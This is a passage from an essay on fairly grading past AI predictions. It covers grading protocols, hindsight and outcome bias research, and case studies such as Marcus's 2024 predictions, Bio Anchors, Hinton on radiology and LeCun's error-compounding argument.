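| Very little moat (lasting protection from competitors) for anyone | 0.8 | Unclear, but leaning towards true |
| No robust solution to hallucinations (falsehoods that a model presents as fact) | 1 | Clearly true |
| Modest lasting corporate adoption | 0 | Among the fastest adoptions of any technology |
| Modest profits, split 7 to 10 ways | 0.1 | Very high profits across the industry, in few hands |

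The marks add up to 3.25. Habryka thought one could argue for 4, but that 5 would be a stretch. Marcus called the grading uncharitable.

Their sharpest disagreement was about GPT-5. Marcus said that its absence was his explicit yardstick, that practically everybody had expected it soon, and that he deserved credit for predicting otherwise. OpenAI did not release a model called GPT-5 in 2024. But the main claim in his prediction was "no massive advance", and it mentioned GPT-5 only in brackets. Another reader pointed out that if the brackets decide the matter, the result depends on what OpenAI calls its models, because it could have sold one of its reasoning models as GPT-5 without changing anything else. It is probably fairest to split the prediction, mark "no GPT-5" true, and leave "no massive advance" undecided unless both sides can agree on what "massive" meant.

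The test also depends on how the grader writes the negation. A true negation covers every outcome that the original excludes. Habryka negated "modest lasting corporate adoption" as adoption that is either close to zero or among the fastest in American history, which leaves out outcomes such as adoption that is quick but breaks no records. The original phrase was also ambiguous, since Marcus may have meant that little of the adoption would last. Habryka accepted that this reading gave Marcus a better case, and that nobody could yet tell how much would last. Marcus also had a point about profits, because much of Habryka's evidence concerned Nvidia, which makes the chips that AI companies buy, and the prediction was more naturally about the companies that build the models.

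Sometimes a prediction fails because it is too precise. If Marcus had written "at least 7" instead of "7 to 10", that prediction would have counted as correct.

Predictions can be judged by two groups of graders, so that the decision doesn't rest with one person. One group sees only the prediction, the other sees only its negation, and each person says whether the statement came true. If 65% accept "voice assistants are ubiquitous" and 55% accept "voice assistants are not ubiquitous", the total is 120%, so at least some people would have accepted either statement. A reader suggested this check for Kurzweil's predictions and expected totals above 100%, as in similar experiments with horoscopes.

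### Near-tautologies

Some predictions fit almost any outcome. Suppose somebody says of an AI company that loses money every year, "It will raise more money or it will fail." This would be false only if the company survived without new funds, by turning a profit or living on its savings. If hardly anyone thinks this possible, the speaker has little risk of being wrong. An optimist might similarly say, "AI will keep improving, though there will be setbacks."

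The grader should list statements that can't turn out to be wrong but leave them out of the score. Marking them "true" is no evidence of the speaker's foresight, and a few dozen of them would distort the score. A deadline can turn such a statement into a real prediction, because "It will fail before the end of 2027" can be wrong.

A safe prediction differs from a meaningless one because it could have failed. Continued economic growth was a good bet in 1999, but a worldwide collapse was possible, so that prediction belongs in the count with a note that it was easy. Luu marked as correct the prediction that translation software would be of "much higher quality" in 2019, but called it basically meaningless. It is hard to imagine how the prediction could have been false after twenty years of work on such software.

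The volunteers who judged the predictions for 2019 were told to ignore how trivial a statement was, so "People will breathe oxygen" would count as true. This separates truth from difficulty, but someone then has to remove the truisms before calculating a hit rate.

Setting a prediction aside as a truism is risky, because it may only seem obvious in hindsight. The prediction with the best average mark for 2019 was that the existence of a human underclass would still be an issue. It sounds like a truism now, but Armstrong defended it because many people in 1999 expected utopian changes. A grader should therefore set a statement aside only if it was practically certain to come true when the speaker made it, and should decide this before looking at the results.

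### A short protocol

1. **Write the rule first.** It should say how to treat compound predictions, how late is too late, which people and places count, what number each vague word stands for, and when a statement is undecidable or a near-tautology. Publish it before anyone looks up an outcome.
2. **Use at least two graders who don't know the author.** Remove names, mix the statements of sceptics and optimists, and let the graders work separately. Ask them afterwards whether they recognised anyone, since famous predictions are hard to disguise.
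3. **Report how often they agreed.** Raw agreement flatters graders who give one verdict most of the time. If two graders each mark 70 of 100 predictions wrong and the rest right, they would agree on about 58 by chance (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58). If they actually agree on 80, they have achieved (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 52%, of the agreement that chance leaves open. Statisticians call this figure Cohen's kappa.
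4. **Publish the disputes.** Show the graders the forecaster's own defence after they have marked, in case they missed a fact, and print both the old mark and the new one. Where they still disagree, print both verdicts with the reasons, so that a reader who prefers another rule can recalculate the score.

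## Judging by what could be known at the time

A fair judge of a prediction considers both whether it was true and whether the speaker had good reasons for it at the time. Suppose somebody said in August 2021 that by the following June no computer program would score above 20% on MATH, a set of competition problems for strong high-school students. The claim was false, but experienced forecasters believed it too, so the error alone doesn't show that the speaker was foolish. Somebody else might have guessed 50% for no good reason and been right.

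The second verdict is harder because the judge already knows the outcome and so is prone to hindsight bias. Outcome bias also makes a decision look wise or foolish depending on how it turned out, even when the judge knows exactly what the odds were.

### Hindsight bias

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff ran the best-known experiments in the 1970s. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of his 1975 paper, describes how he gave about 370 students in Israel short accounts of events they were unlikely to know. One was a war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. The possible outcomes were a British victory, a Gurkha victory, a stalemate with a peace settlement, and a stalemate without one. Some students read only the account. The rest also read a sentence presenting one of the outcomes as the true one, which for most of them was false. All the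 students then estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the account.

Students who didn't know the outcome gave a British victory a probability of 33.8% on average, while those who had read that the British won gave it 57.2%. False reports had the same effect. Students who believed that the Gurkhas had won gave a Gurkha victory a probability of 38.4%, compared with 21.3% among those who didn't know the outcome. Across the accounts, reporting an outcome raised its estimated probability in all 24 comparisons, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

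The students also changed their minds about which facts mattered. The account mentioned that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". On a seven-point scale of importance, students rated this fact 5.78 if they thought the British had won and 4.11 if they thought the Gurkhas had.

Giving an outcome a higher probability in hindsight can be reasonable. Fischhoff concedes that someone who hears of a Gurkha victory may learn something about how badly the British suffered from the climate. He therefore gave 80 other students an outcome and told them to answer as they would have without knowing it. The gap was still 9.2 points, not significantly smaller than before. Another 94 students had to guess the answers of students who didn't know the outcome. Those who knew an outcome still gave it 8.7 points more than those who didn't. Anyone who judges old predictions has much the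 same task as this last group.

People misremember their own forecasts too. Shortly before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people how likely various events were, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, they asked the same people to recall their estimates. People remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened, and lower ones to events they believed hadn't. A commentator who says "I always thought this would happen" may sincerely misremember what he thought.

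FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, part of an online atlas of replications, lists one successful and two failed attempts to repeat the 1975 experiments. Chen and colleagues succeeded in 2021, when they repeated the second experiment with 890 people. Seda and colleagues, who reported one of the failures in 2025, concluded that the original has low replicability. Researchers have found hindsight bias in many other settings over fifty years, so the evidence for the bias itself is stronger than the evidence for the figure of 10.8 points.

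Telling Fischhoff's students to ignore the outcome barely helped, and later research has found that warning people about the bias also has little effect. Changing how graders work through the past event may help more. Fischhoff's favoured explanation is that people immediately fit an outcome into everything else they know, and then find it hard to imagine a different one. A grader can counter this by arguing in writing for the outcome that didn't happen, using only sources from before the date. That seems worth the effort, though the grader will still know what happened. The surest method is to show the evidence to people who don't know the outcome.

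### Outcome bias

A judge who estimates the old odds correctly can still be unfair by letting the outcome affect the judgment. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 American undergraduates to rate the thinking behind medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician chose a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but that killed 8% of patients. The students rated the decision 0.85 on average when the man lived and −0.05 when he died. Over all the matched cases, success added 0.70 to the rating.

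Baron and Hershey asked eight of the students whether they ought to take the outcome into account. Seven said no and one was unsure. Four of the eight believed they hadn't taken it into account, but all four had rated the successful decisions higher.

Outcomes also affected ratings in an experiment that replaced the operation with a gamble, where nobody could have known more than the stated odds. A man chose an 80% chance of $300, decided by a fair roulette wheel, over a certain $200. On a scale from −30 to 30, the average rating of his decision was 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he got nothing. The students may have suspected that the physician knew something they didn't, but hidden information can't explain the difference in the gamble's ratings.

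This effect has held up better in replication. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) repeated the medical experiment with 692 people online and found a bias in the same direction. Many of the original students had copied an earlier answer, which was impossible in the replication because it compared separate groups. Lipshitz also found the bias among Israeli army officers. In *Either a medal or a corporal*, they judged versions of one military decision and considered it more justified when it succeeded.

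Outcomes are sometimes fair evidence about a decision. Baron and Hershey accept them when the judge doesn't know what the decision-maker knew, because the result is then a clue to it. They also accept that people can learn about the odds from the outcomes of a series of similar decisions. A judge who has a forecaster's written reasons therefore learns little from one miss, but should doubt those reasons after thirty misses in a row.

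### Forecasts written at the time

Forecasts made in 2021 are the best evidence of what people expected from AI at the time. In August 2021, the Berkeley researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind. Forecasters predicted the best score any AI system would reach on each of four benchmarks by 30 June 2022. One was MATH, on which the best score at the time was 6.9%. Another was MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, on which the best language model scored 44% in 2020.

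| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Actual best score |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (academic and professional subjects) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Recognising actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Recognising images altered to fool the system | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The forecasters also gave ranges that they thought were 90% likely to contain each result. The results for MATH and MMLU fell outside these ranges, and the other two fell inside. Progress on the altered images was slower than the forecasters expected.

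It was reasonable in 2021 to expect a low MATH score for the next year. The contest's forecasters may not have tried hard, since prizes came to about $20 per participant per question, and Hypermind's software limited how wide a range they could enter. But Eli Lifland, an experienced forecaster who took part, thought that even without that limit, the result would very likely have beaten his 95th percentile, the score he considered only 5% likely to be exceeded. Steinhardt also paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record, about $2,500 for a forecast of the MATH score in 2026. The group gave only about a 25% chance that the score would be above 50.3% even by then. Steinhardt himself had expected slower progress than the contest's forecasters did.

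The forecasters' confidence in this estimate was less reasonable. A reader pointed out afterwards that researchers had tried few models and methods on MATH, which left a lot of room for surprise. On an earlier language benchmark, LAMBADA, the best score had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year. The reader admitted to arguing with hindsight, but forecasters could have found this precedent in 2021. A judge can therefore say that the central estimate was defensible but the range was too narrow.

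The date of publication mattered as well. The 50.3% came from a model called Minerva, whose results appeared on the day of the contest's first deadline. The previous record was about 7% (Steinhardt, 2023, *AI forecasting two years in*). If Minerva's makers had waited a day, the forecast of 12.7% would have been slightly too high, though the forecasters' reasoning would have been no better or worse.

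Minerva also changed what a reasonable person could believe. In a forecasting tournament held in the summer and autumn of 2022, generalist forecasters with strong records initially put their 95th percentile for the 2024 MATH score at 55%. Steinhardt attributes this to their failure to predict Minerva, and suggests that the AI experts may have done better only because they had heard of it in time. A claim made in June 2022 may therefore deserve a different verdict from the same claim made that August.

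In July 2022, Steinhardt published his own forecasts for June 2023, together with his reasons. The actual scores fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast for MATH and the 66th for MMLU, so he was close on both. Because he had written down his reasons, people judging the forecasts don't need to guess what he was thinking. He could also see from them that he had allowed for bigger models but forgotten that their makers would train them on more data.

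### How surprised were the experts?

Few AI researchers write down forecasts, so the evidence of what the rest expected is weaker. In 2023, Ajeya Cotra and Kelsey Piper reviewed it on the blog Planned Obsolescence and concluded that most experts hadn't expected the progress in language models of 2022 and 2023. Besides Steinhardt's contest, they relied on two surveys in which Katja Grace asked experts when AI would reach various milestones. The answers from 2016 were reasonably well calibrated, although language and programming advanced faster than the experts had expected, and robotics and game-playing more slowly. In the mid-2022 survey, experts thought it would take years before AI could write a high-school history essay, but ChatGPT and GPT-4 could do it within months.

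Cotra and Piper also quote prominent researchers who said they were astonished. Such statements are easy to collect after a breakthrough, and people who expected it have less reason to comment. The surveys are better evidence because the experts answered before they knew what would happen. Later surveys, such as the one for 2025 that Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses, have made records of advance predictions more common.

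Interviews can show what people argued about at the time, which a survey can't. Quanta Magazine interviewed 19 current and former researchers in computer processing of language. Several remembered the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. R. Thomas McCoy's research team discussed looking into transformers and decided that they were "clearly just a flash in the pan". In a reading group at the University of Texas, the professor Ray Mooney was unimpressed by the paper, while his student Nazneen Rajani thought it looked like a turning point.

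The interviews took place years after the events, and the Nixon study found that people tend to remember having expected what happened. Interviewees who admit they were surprised therefore deserve more trust than those who remember foreseeing the outcome.

An honest error can also be good research. When the linguist Christopher Potts first got access to GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, he set out to prove that it had only memorised its answers by asking it logic questions. After repeated attempts, he told his group that it was "definitely much more than a party trick". His first claim was wrong, but he had stated it in a form he could test, and he dropped it after testing it.

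Carlini (2025) judges himself more harshly in *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*. A computer scientist who studied language models as toys, he writes that he was "clearly and obviously wrong" about their future from about 2018 to 2021. He had thought that training a program to predict the next word could never give coherent answers longer than a few paragraphs. The claim was wrong, but "obviously" reflects what he knew in 2025. In 2018 he had little evidence against his view. He had much more after GPT-3 and says he still kept the view, so the criticism is fairer for the later years.

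### When "nobody could have known" is false

The usual defence of a failed prediction, that nobody could have known better, does not hold if other people said at the time that the prediction was wrong and gave reasons anyone could check.

Before GPT-3, when Sam Bowman was a professor at New York University, he checked the results that researchers submitted to a benchmark's public ranking. He told Quanta he noticed that more and more of the gains came from applying old or simple ideas at a larger scale. While most of his colleagues assumed that transformers wouldn't get much better without new breakthroughs, he began to expect powerful general systems. This account is also from memory, but his paper on underclaiming shows that in 2021 he was already warning colleagues not to understate what the models could do.

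In the summer of 2022, months before ChatGPT, researchers surveyed colleagues across their field about 30 "potentially controversial positions", including that AI could soon lead to revolutionary changes in society. Liam Dugan, then a doctoral student, read the survey at his first conference. He knew that some people expected scale to produce general intelligence, but he thought they were crazy. "At the time, I just brushed them off," he told Quanta.

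But finding one person who was right doesn't show that everyone else was unreasonable. Among thousands of researchers, some will guess correctly by luck, and hindsight makes them easy to pick out. In *Hindsight bias*, Fischhoff looks back on his doctoral research and names a study of Pearl Harbor by the historian Roberta Wohlstetter as a strong influence. She described how people blamed the naval commander for missing signals of the Japanese attack that had been buried in noise. Anyone who quotes Bowman to judge others should also look for equally careful people who predicted the opposite, and compare their reasons. The fairest complaint against a sceptic of 2021 is usually that he ignored a good argument. If he gave it a sensible answer, he was reasonable even though he was wrong.

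What people could have known also depends on how exact the claim was. Chris Callison-Burch, another professor, doubts that anyone predicted ChatGPT, but he says that GPT-3 had prepared him for it. People may have been unable to predict the month of ChatGPT's release but able to predict the general direction of progress.

### The slowdown reports of late 2024

In late 2024, three news organisations reported in quick succession that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had run into problems with their next models. Many people concluded that AI progress was slowing. Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor reviewed the evidence about a month later in *Is AI progress slowing down?*, so their post is a useful record of what an outsider could know then.

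The reports concerned model scaling, making a model better by training a larger one on more data with more computing power. Narayanan and his colleagues saw no reason to doubt that companies had trained larger models and not released them. But the companies could have had several reasons. For example, the models might have been barely better than GPT-4, or there might have been technical trouble that the companies could fix. Developers had already used most of the easily available text, so further progress needed new ideas, and nobody outside the companies knew how many they had tried. The three therefore called it premature to declare model scaling dead, although they had earlier warned against too much faith in it.

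They also described a second route, inference scaling, in which a model does more computing while it answers a question. OpenAI's o1, which was already public, worked this way and did better than earlier models at mathematics and coding. They expected rapid progress from this method in the short term, though more in some subjects than in others.

Evidence from the following months supported part of each side's case. In March 2025, Carlini observed that OpenAI's new and much more expensive GPT-4.5 was only slightly better than GPT-4 on most measures. He also cited o1 and its successors as evidence against claims of a plateau. Looking back on 2025, Epoch AI says that AI progress had obviously been fast.

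So the verdict depends on what a person said in November 2024. "Larger models are bringing smaller gains" was reasonable, and GPT-4.5 later gave it some support. "Model scaling is finished" went beyond the evidence, even if it turns out to be true. "AI has stopped improving" was false and hard to defend even then, because anyone who said it had to explain away o1. Zitron's remark about products trapped in amber dates from the same weeks. An optimist who promised that scaling would continue as before also had to explain why no company had released a much larger model.

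People inside the companies sometimes knew more than the public. One participant in the forecasting contests stayed out of the MMLU question because he had learned GPT-4's result many months before the public did. A judge should hold him to a higher standard on that question than an outsider. Narayanan and his colleagues argue that such an advantage lasts a few months at most, which matters little for a forecast three years ahead. They add that insiders have a commercial interest in what they predict. That is a reason to check insiders' statements against other evidence from the time, whether a founder is praising scaling while raising money for it or dismissing it when he can't afford it.

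### Claims about a model that no longer exists

Reports of a model's performance can be hard to check later, because companies withdraw old models. The computer scientist Yejin Choi told Quanta about a paper from late 2023 in which she showed that the latest GPT models, which seemed good at multiplication, became very bad at it with three- or four-digit numbers. Some readers asked whether she had done the experiments correctly. Typing a few multiplication problems into ChatGPT today wouldn't settle the question, because a newer model, perhaps with a calculator, would answer. Treating its answers as evidence about 2023 would unfairly favor the enthusiasts of that time over the critics.

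**Stored outputs** are the most direct evidence. The best is a complete file of a model's answers to a fixed list of questions, with the date, model version and settings. Screenshots are weaker because people save the answers that amuse or impress them, and an error rate can't be calculated from screenshots without the total number of answers.

Scores published at the time can supply the rate if the test matches the claim. In 2023, the record on MATH was 69.6% under rules that excluded calculators. Soon afterwards, a version of GPT-4 that could run code reached 84.3%. A claim from that summer about AI and mathematics could be fair for one setup and unfair for the other. Spending limits also affect scores. Narayanan and his colleagues report that the best system scored 38% on a test of reproducing research papers' results, but they had allowed each model only $4.

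**Open-weight models from the time of a claim** can be used to test it years later, because anyone who kept a copy of the published weights can run the same model. The grader can write new questions, which the model can't have seen in training. If an open model from 2023 succeeds, the claim "no language model can do this" was already false in 2023. If it fails, the claim may still have been false, because a better closed model might have succeeded. GPT-3 was closed, and some researchers objected at the time that experiments on a company's product weren't reproducible.

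A new test of an old model can also reveal an ability that nobody knew how to use. When Steinhardt's forecasters made their predictions in 2021, the published MATH results for GPT-3 didn't use the later technique of having the model reason step by step before answering. If such a technique gets a correct answer from an old model today, the claim "this model can't do it" was false when it was made, but someone who made it after a careful test with the methods of the day was still reasonable.

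## Telling a wrong capability estimate from a wrong model of the technology

When a prediction fails, the speaker may have made a wrong capability estimate or had a wrong model of the technology. A wrong capability estimate is an error about a quantity, such as how good a system will be or when it will be that good. A wrong model is a mistaken account of how the technology works and what drives or limits its progress.

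Two readers of *On being wrong about AI* (2023), a blog post by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, described predictions that failed, one because of a wrong estimate and the other because of a wrong theory. Ernie Davis recalled predicting in about 1988, "with perfect confidence", that nobody would ever have anything like YouTube. He hadn't realised how much bandwidth could grow, and the same reasoning with a better figure for bandwidth would have given the right answer. Misha Belkin, who studies the theory of machine learning, recalled that researchers in 2010 thought they understood that theory reasonably well, and that it suggested today's progress would be impossible in the foreseeable future. The theory itself was wrong, so better figures would not have corrected the prediction.

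A model of the technology can also be wrong when the prediction comes true, which gives four combinations:

| | Sound model | Wrong model |
|---|---|---|
| **Right outcome** | The prediction came true for the reasons given | The prediction came true for other reasons |
| **Wrong outcome** | Bad luck, or one bad number in a sound calculation (Davis) | The theory behind the prediction was false (Belkin) |

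The difference matters most for the person's next prediction. Davis can look up the current figure for bandwidth and try again. Someone who was right for the wrong reasons has a good record so far, but that is little reason to trust his next prediction.

### One bad number: Bio Anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, drafted a report known as Bio Anchors. It forecast when "transformative AI" would arrive, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Bio Anchors is the model Luu and Karnofsky argued about.

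Cotra first estimated how much computation it would take to train transformative AI with the methods of 2020. She had no direct way to know, so she used several biological comparisons, or anchors, including the computation a human brain performs and the computation all animal brains performed over the course of evolution. According to Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors*, she spread 90% of the probability over the anchors and kept 10% for the possibility that all of them were much too low. She then estimated how fast better algorithms would reduce the requirement, and how fast falling prices and rising budgets would increase the computation a developer could afford. Transformative AI becomes possible when a developer can afford the required computation. She gave this a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, according to the blogger Scott Alexander's summary in *Biological Anchors*.

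In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander (2026) reviewed Cotra's forecast and concluded that its structure had held up. Progress since 2020 did come largely from more computation, and researchers can express better algorithms as a multiplier on it. Cotra was also fairly close on budgets and prices. But she had expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, and the actual figure was about 200%.

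"Effective compute" is the amount of computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Alexander reports that Cotra expected it to grow 3.6-fold a year, and that it grew 10.7-fold. Suppose the goal requires 10¹² times as much effective compute, the figure he mentions, and growth is steady. At 3.6-fold a year, reaching the goal takes 12 / log₁₀(3.6), or about 22 years. At 10.7-fold, it takes about 12. If we correct only the growth in algorithmic efficiency, from 1.3-fold to 3-fold a year, effective compute grows about 8.3-fold a year. Reaching the goal then takes 13 years, so this correction alone removes most of the error.

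Cotra had taken the figure mainly from a study of how much computation a program needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. The requirement had halved about every 16 months, a gain of about 68% a year. She then assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because no one could work on that goal directly. But even the unadjusted figure was far too low. Later research found that the apparent speed of algorithmic progress varies about tenfold between easy tasks, where researchers have already found most of the improvements, and hard ones. So the figure was wrong partly because of a small mistake about the technology, the belief that a rate measured on an old, easy task would also hold for the most advanced systems.

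There are good reasons to doubt that Bio Anchors had only one flaw. Nobody can yet call the forecast itself wrong, because it gave a 50% chance by 2052 and it is only 2026. Alexander calls the date implausible because most current forecasts are earlier. So far, only the growth rate that Cotra put into the model has been settled.

Alexander also reports that the newer growth figures bring a successor model, published by Tom Davidson in 2023, to an arrival date of 2030. But in *Takeoff speeds update crunch time*, which reran Davidson's model, new growth figures alone moved full automation of the economy from 2040 to late 2034. A second change cut the computation required by a factor of about 5,000, on the judgment that the AI systems of 2024 could already do about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. That change alone moved the date to 2032. The two changes together moved it to about 2030, so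 the estimate of the computation required mattered at least as much as the growth figures.

Bio Anchors' estimate of how far AI had to go also rested on a weak input. Cotra estimated that the algorithms of 2020 were about 300 times worse than the brain. David Schneider-Joseph, whose comment Alexander reprinted in *Open Thread 422*, points out that she based this on comparing things like dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Most of these comparisons would have given nearly the same answer 20 years earlier or later, so they are weak evidence about the algorithms of 2020.

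Even the corrected growth figure is in dispute. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, puts the gain at 16-fold to 60-fold a year, compared with about 3-fold in the standard study. In the simple calculation above, with computation itself growing 3.6-fold, those rates would put transformative AI between 2025 and 2027, which looks too early instead of too late. However, they measure the yearly drop in the computation needed to match a level that some AI has already reached, and may not apply to reaching a new level.

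*Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors* rejects the method altogether. Rough estimates work when each quantity is about right. If five quantities are each wrong by a factor of two, in random directions, the errors partly cancel and the product is typically wrong by a factor of less than five. But this fails if the forecaster has no idea about one of the quantities. The critic's example is the evolutionary anchor, in which nematodes (tiny worms) account for over 90% of the computation. Alexander argues that the highest and lowest anchors cancel out, and that keeping only the most plausible one barely changes the result. This doesn't reassure the critic, because a process that produced one absurd input may have produced others.

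Cotra's structure was useful because other people could measure its parts and find the worst one, which they couldn't have done with a hunch. The evidence supports the claim that one bad number made her growth rate too low, but not the claim that this number fully explains her date.

### A right outcome with the wrong mechanism

In a 2009 podcast, Aaronson told Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned about the dangers of AI, that he knew of no principle ruling out superhuman AI, but that for all he knew it was thousands of years away. Yudkowsky was incredulous. When people ridiculed Aaronson for this in 2023, he agreed that he had been wrong, but said Yudkowsky hadn't foreseen what happened either. By Aaronson's account, Yudkowsky expected someone to discover a revolutionary "key" to AI. Instead, neural networks (programs loosely inspired by brain cells) kept improving as companies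 made them much larger. One reader commented that Yudkowsky had been right, but that his reasons were wrong and Aaronson's were right.

Yudkowsky's defenders reply that he never said neural networks couldn't work. They read his 2008 posts as a warning about safety, since nobody understands what goes on inside these networks. He was also mocking people who trusted neural networks just because they resemble the brain, and one can reject a bad argument without rejecting its conclusion. Some add that he might have kept quiet about a method he considered dangerous, even if he expected it to succeed.

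Yudkowsky's posts make this hard to accept in full. He compared building AI without a theory of intelligence to building a flying machine knowing only that birds somehow fly. He listed running neural networks on powerful computers among the ways people convince themselves they don't need such a theory. That reads as doubt about whether the method would work, as well as whether it would be safe. The Montgolfier brothers are a good counterexample, since they built a working balloon while believing that smoke, not hot air, made it rise. Forecasters also can't be given credit for expectations they never made public.

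Yudkowsky has a better defence in an essay he wrote in 2021 against Bio Anchors. As Alexander reconstructs it, he argued that AI would come before the 2050s, either because existing methods would succeed quickly or because researchers would find a new one in the meantime. That conclusion doesn't depend on which method succeeds, so progress by scaling doesn't count against it. But he published the essay after GPT-3, and it can't change what he expected in 2009.

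It seems fair to credit Yudkowsky with taking fast progress seriously when Aaronson didn't, but not with getting the mechanism right. Aaronson's view of the evidence was defensible, since he knew of no trend that anyone could reliably extend to human-level AI. He writes that his mistake was to put the burden of proof only on people who predicted a dramatic change. Nobody knew when the change would come, and he had wrongly treated that as support for thinking it wouldn't come soon.

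Peter Norvig, a co-author of the standard textbook on AI, described a similar problem in the comments. He thinks Kurzweil's method often amounts to assuming that because some things grow exponentially, the next thing will too. Yet he believes Kurzweil's record is better than his own, and has come to lean towards Kurzweil. He gives no count to support this, and graders have disagreed widely about Kurzweil's record. Still, a long and properly graded record of success would be evidence that a method works, even if its author explains it badly.

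### Right about the task, wrong about the job

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told an audience in Toronto, "People should stop training radiologists now." He thought it was obvious that deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, would do better than radiologists within five years, though he said it might take ten.

The claim about radiology has two parts, one about the technology and one about the profession. The part about the technology was partly right. By 2025 American regulators had authorised more than 700 AI products for radiology, though most detect only one or a few conditions. In MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening with more than 100,000 women, AI-supported screening found 29% more cancers than the usual reading by two radiologists and reduced the reading workload by 44%. But radiologists still took part, so the trial doesn't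 show that AI does better without them.

The claim about the profession was wrong. American hospitals offered a record number of training places in diagnostic radiology in 2025, about 1,200, and many still couldn't find enough radiologists. Besides reading scans, radiologists advise other doctors, perform procedures and take legal responsibility for the diagnosis. Faster reading can also lead doctors to order more scans.

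Hinton therefore had a roughly sound model of neural networks but a poor model of the job. A judge should mark the two claims separately, or sceptics will cite the employment figures as proof that AI can't read scans, and enthusiasts will cite the scan results as proof that the jobs are about to go. The error about the job could also have done more harm. A doctor who began specialist training in 2016 would have finished around the end of Hinton's five years, so hospitals that took his advice would have made the later shortage worse.

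### Do errors compound?

Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks, has argued since 2023 that language models can't be relied on for long answers, as part of his wider case that they won't lead to human-level intelligence. A model produces its answer one token at a time. Suppose each token has a probability *e* of being a mistake that takes the answer off course for good. An answer of *n* tokens is right only if every one of them is right. If the errors are independent, the probability of that is

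(1 − *e*)ⁿ

With *e* = 0.01, the model gets 100 steps right 37% of the time and 1,000 steps right only 0.004% of the time, or about once in 23,000 attempts.

The arithmetic is correct, so any fault must be in the assumptions. One assumption is that nothing corrects a mistake. Programmers often make mistakes and still finish long programs, because they run the code, see that it fails and repair it. If a model makes an error on 1% of its steps but catches and repairs 95% of those errors, only 0.05% of its steps end in a lasting mistake, and it completes 1,000 steps without one 61% of the time.

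| Steps | No errors repaired | 95% of errors repaired |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99.5% |
| 100 | 37% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 61% |
| 10,000 | practically 0% | 0.7% |

The last row supports LeCun's argument. Repair allows much longer answers to succeed, but if the repair rate stays fixed, sufficiently long answers are still unlikely to succeed.

The assumption that errors are independent matters just as much. A model could misunderstand one task in ten, get 10% of its steps wrong on that task and make no mistakes on the other nine. Its average error rate per step would still be 1%, but it would succeed on at least 90% of tasks, however long they are.

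The argument can be checked against measurements from 2026. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, rates the difficulty of a software task by how long it would take a human expert. A model's "time horizon" is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Cotra, who now works at METR, discusses the results in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026). Claude Opus 4.6, released by Anthropic that February, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Of METR's 19 tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, the model solved 14 at least some of the time, and four reliably.

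Such work takes far more than 1,000 tokens. If a task takes 100,000 tokens and the model never repairs a mistake, the model can succeed half the time only if fewer than about 7 tokens in a million are fatal errors. So either such errors are extremely rare or models repair most of them, and the uncorrected error rate must be far below 1% per token. But 14 tasks were solved sometimes and only four reliably, which shows that these models still struggle with long tasks, as LeCun would expect.

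Other results suggest that repairing mistakes is a large part of the explanation. Cotra describes AI agents that wrote a web browser or a compiler (a program that translates code into a form a computer can run), work that would take a person weeks or months. The results were imperfect, but better than the measured time horizons would suggest. The tasks had very precise specifications. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) also singles out very large software tasks whose results are easy to check. An agent that can run a test after each change has many chances to notice a mistake. Long projects also tend to divide into parts that somebody can check one at a time, as Cotra points out, so an error in one part needn't ruin the rest.

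LeCun's argument therefore failed as a forecast of what language models could do, mainly because of what it left out, not because *e* needed a better value. But he said the problem couldn't be fixed without a major redesign, and his defenders can argue that training a model to check its own work counts as one.

### How to tell the two errors apart

A judge can start by writing down which results the model of the technology rules out. In LeCun's formula, doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success, whatever the value of *e*. A system that succeeds on half of all 12-hour tasks should therefore succeed on a quarter of 24-hour tasks and about 6% of 48-hour ones. If success falls much more slowly than that on tasks of the same kind, no value of *e* will make the formula fit, which means the model is wrong and not just the estimate of *e*. METR has too few very long tasks to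 show whether this is the case.

Inference scaling is an awkward case for Bio Anchors because Cotra's forecast of training computation didn't measure it. *Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors* treats it as exactly the sort of shift that Yudkowsky had warned about. Alexander considers it too small to matter across a range of twelve powers of ten. A reader of the critic's article took a middle position, arguing that inference scaling had given about two years of progress almost free but soon becomes more expensive than hiring people. The dispute would be easier to settle if Cotra had written in 2020 which kinds of progress would count against her model.

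The direction of the misses is another clue. Random errors should fall on both sides, so a long run of misses on one side suggests a common cause. Alexander notes that Cotra's smaller errors were all in the same direction as the large one. That could be a coincidence, since four independent errors will all fall on the same side one time in eight by chance.

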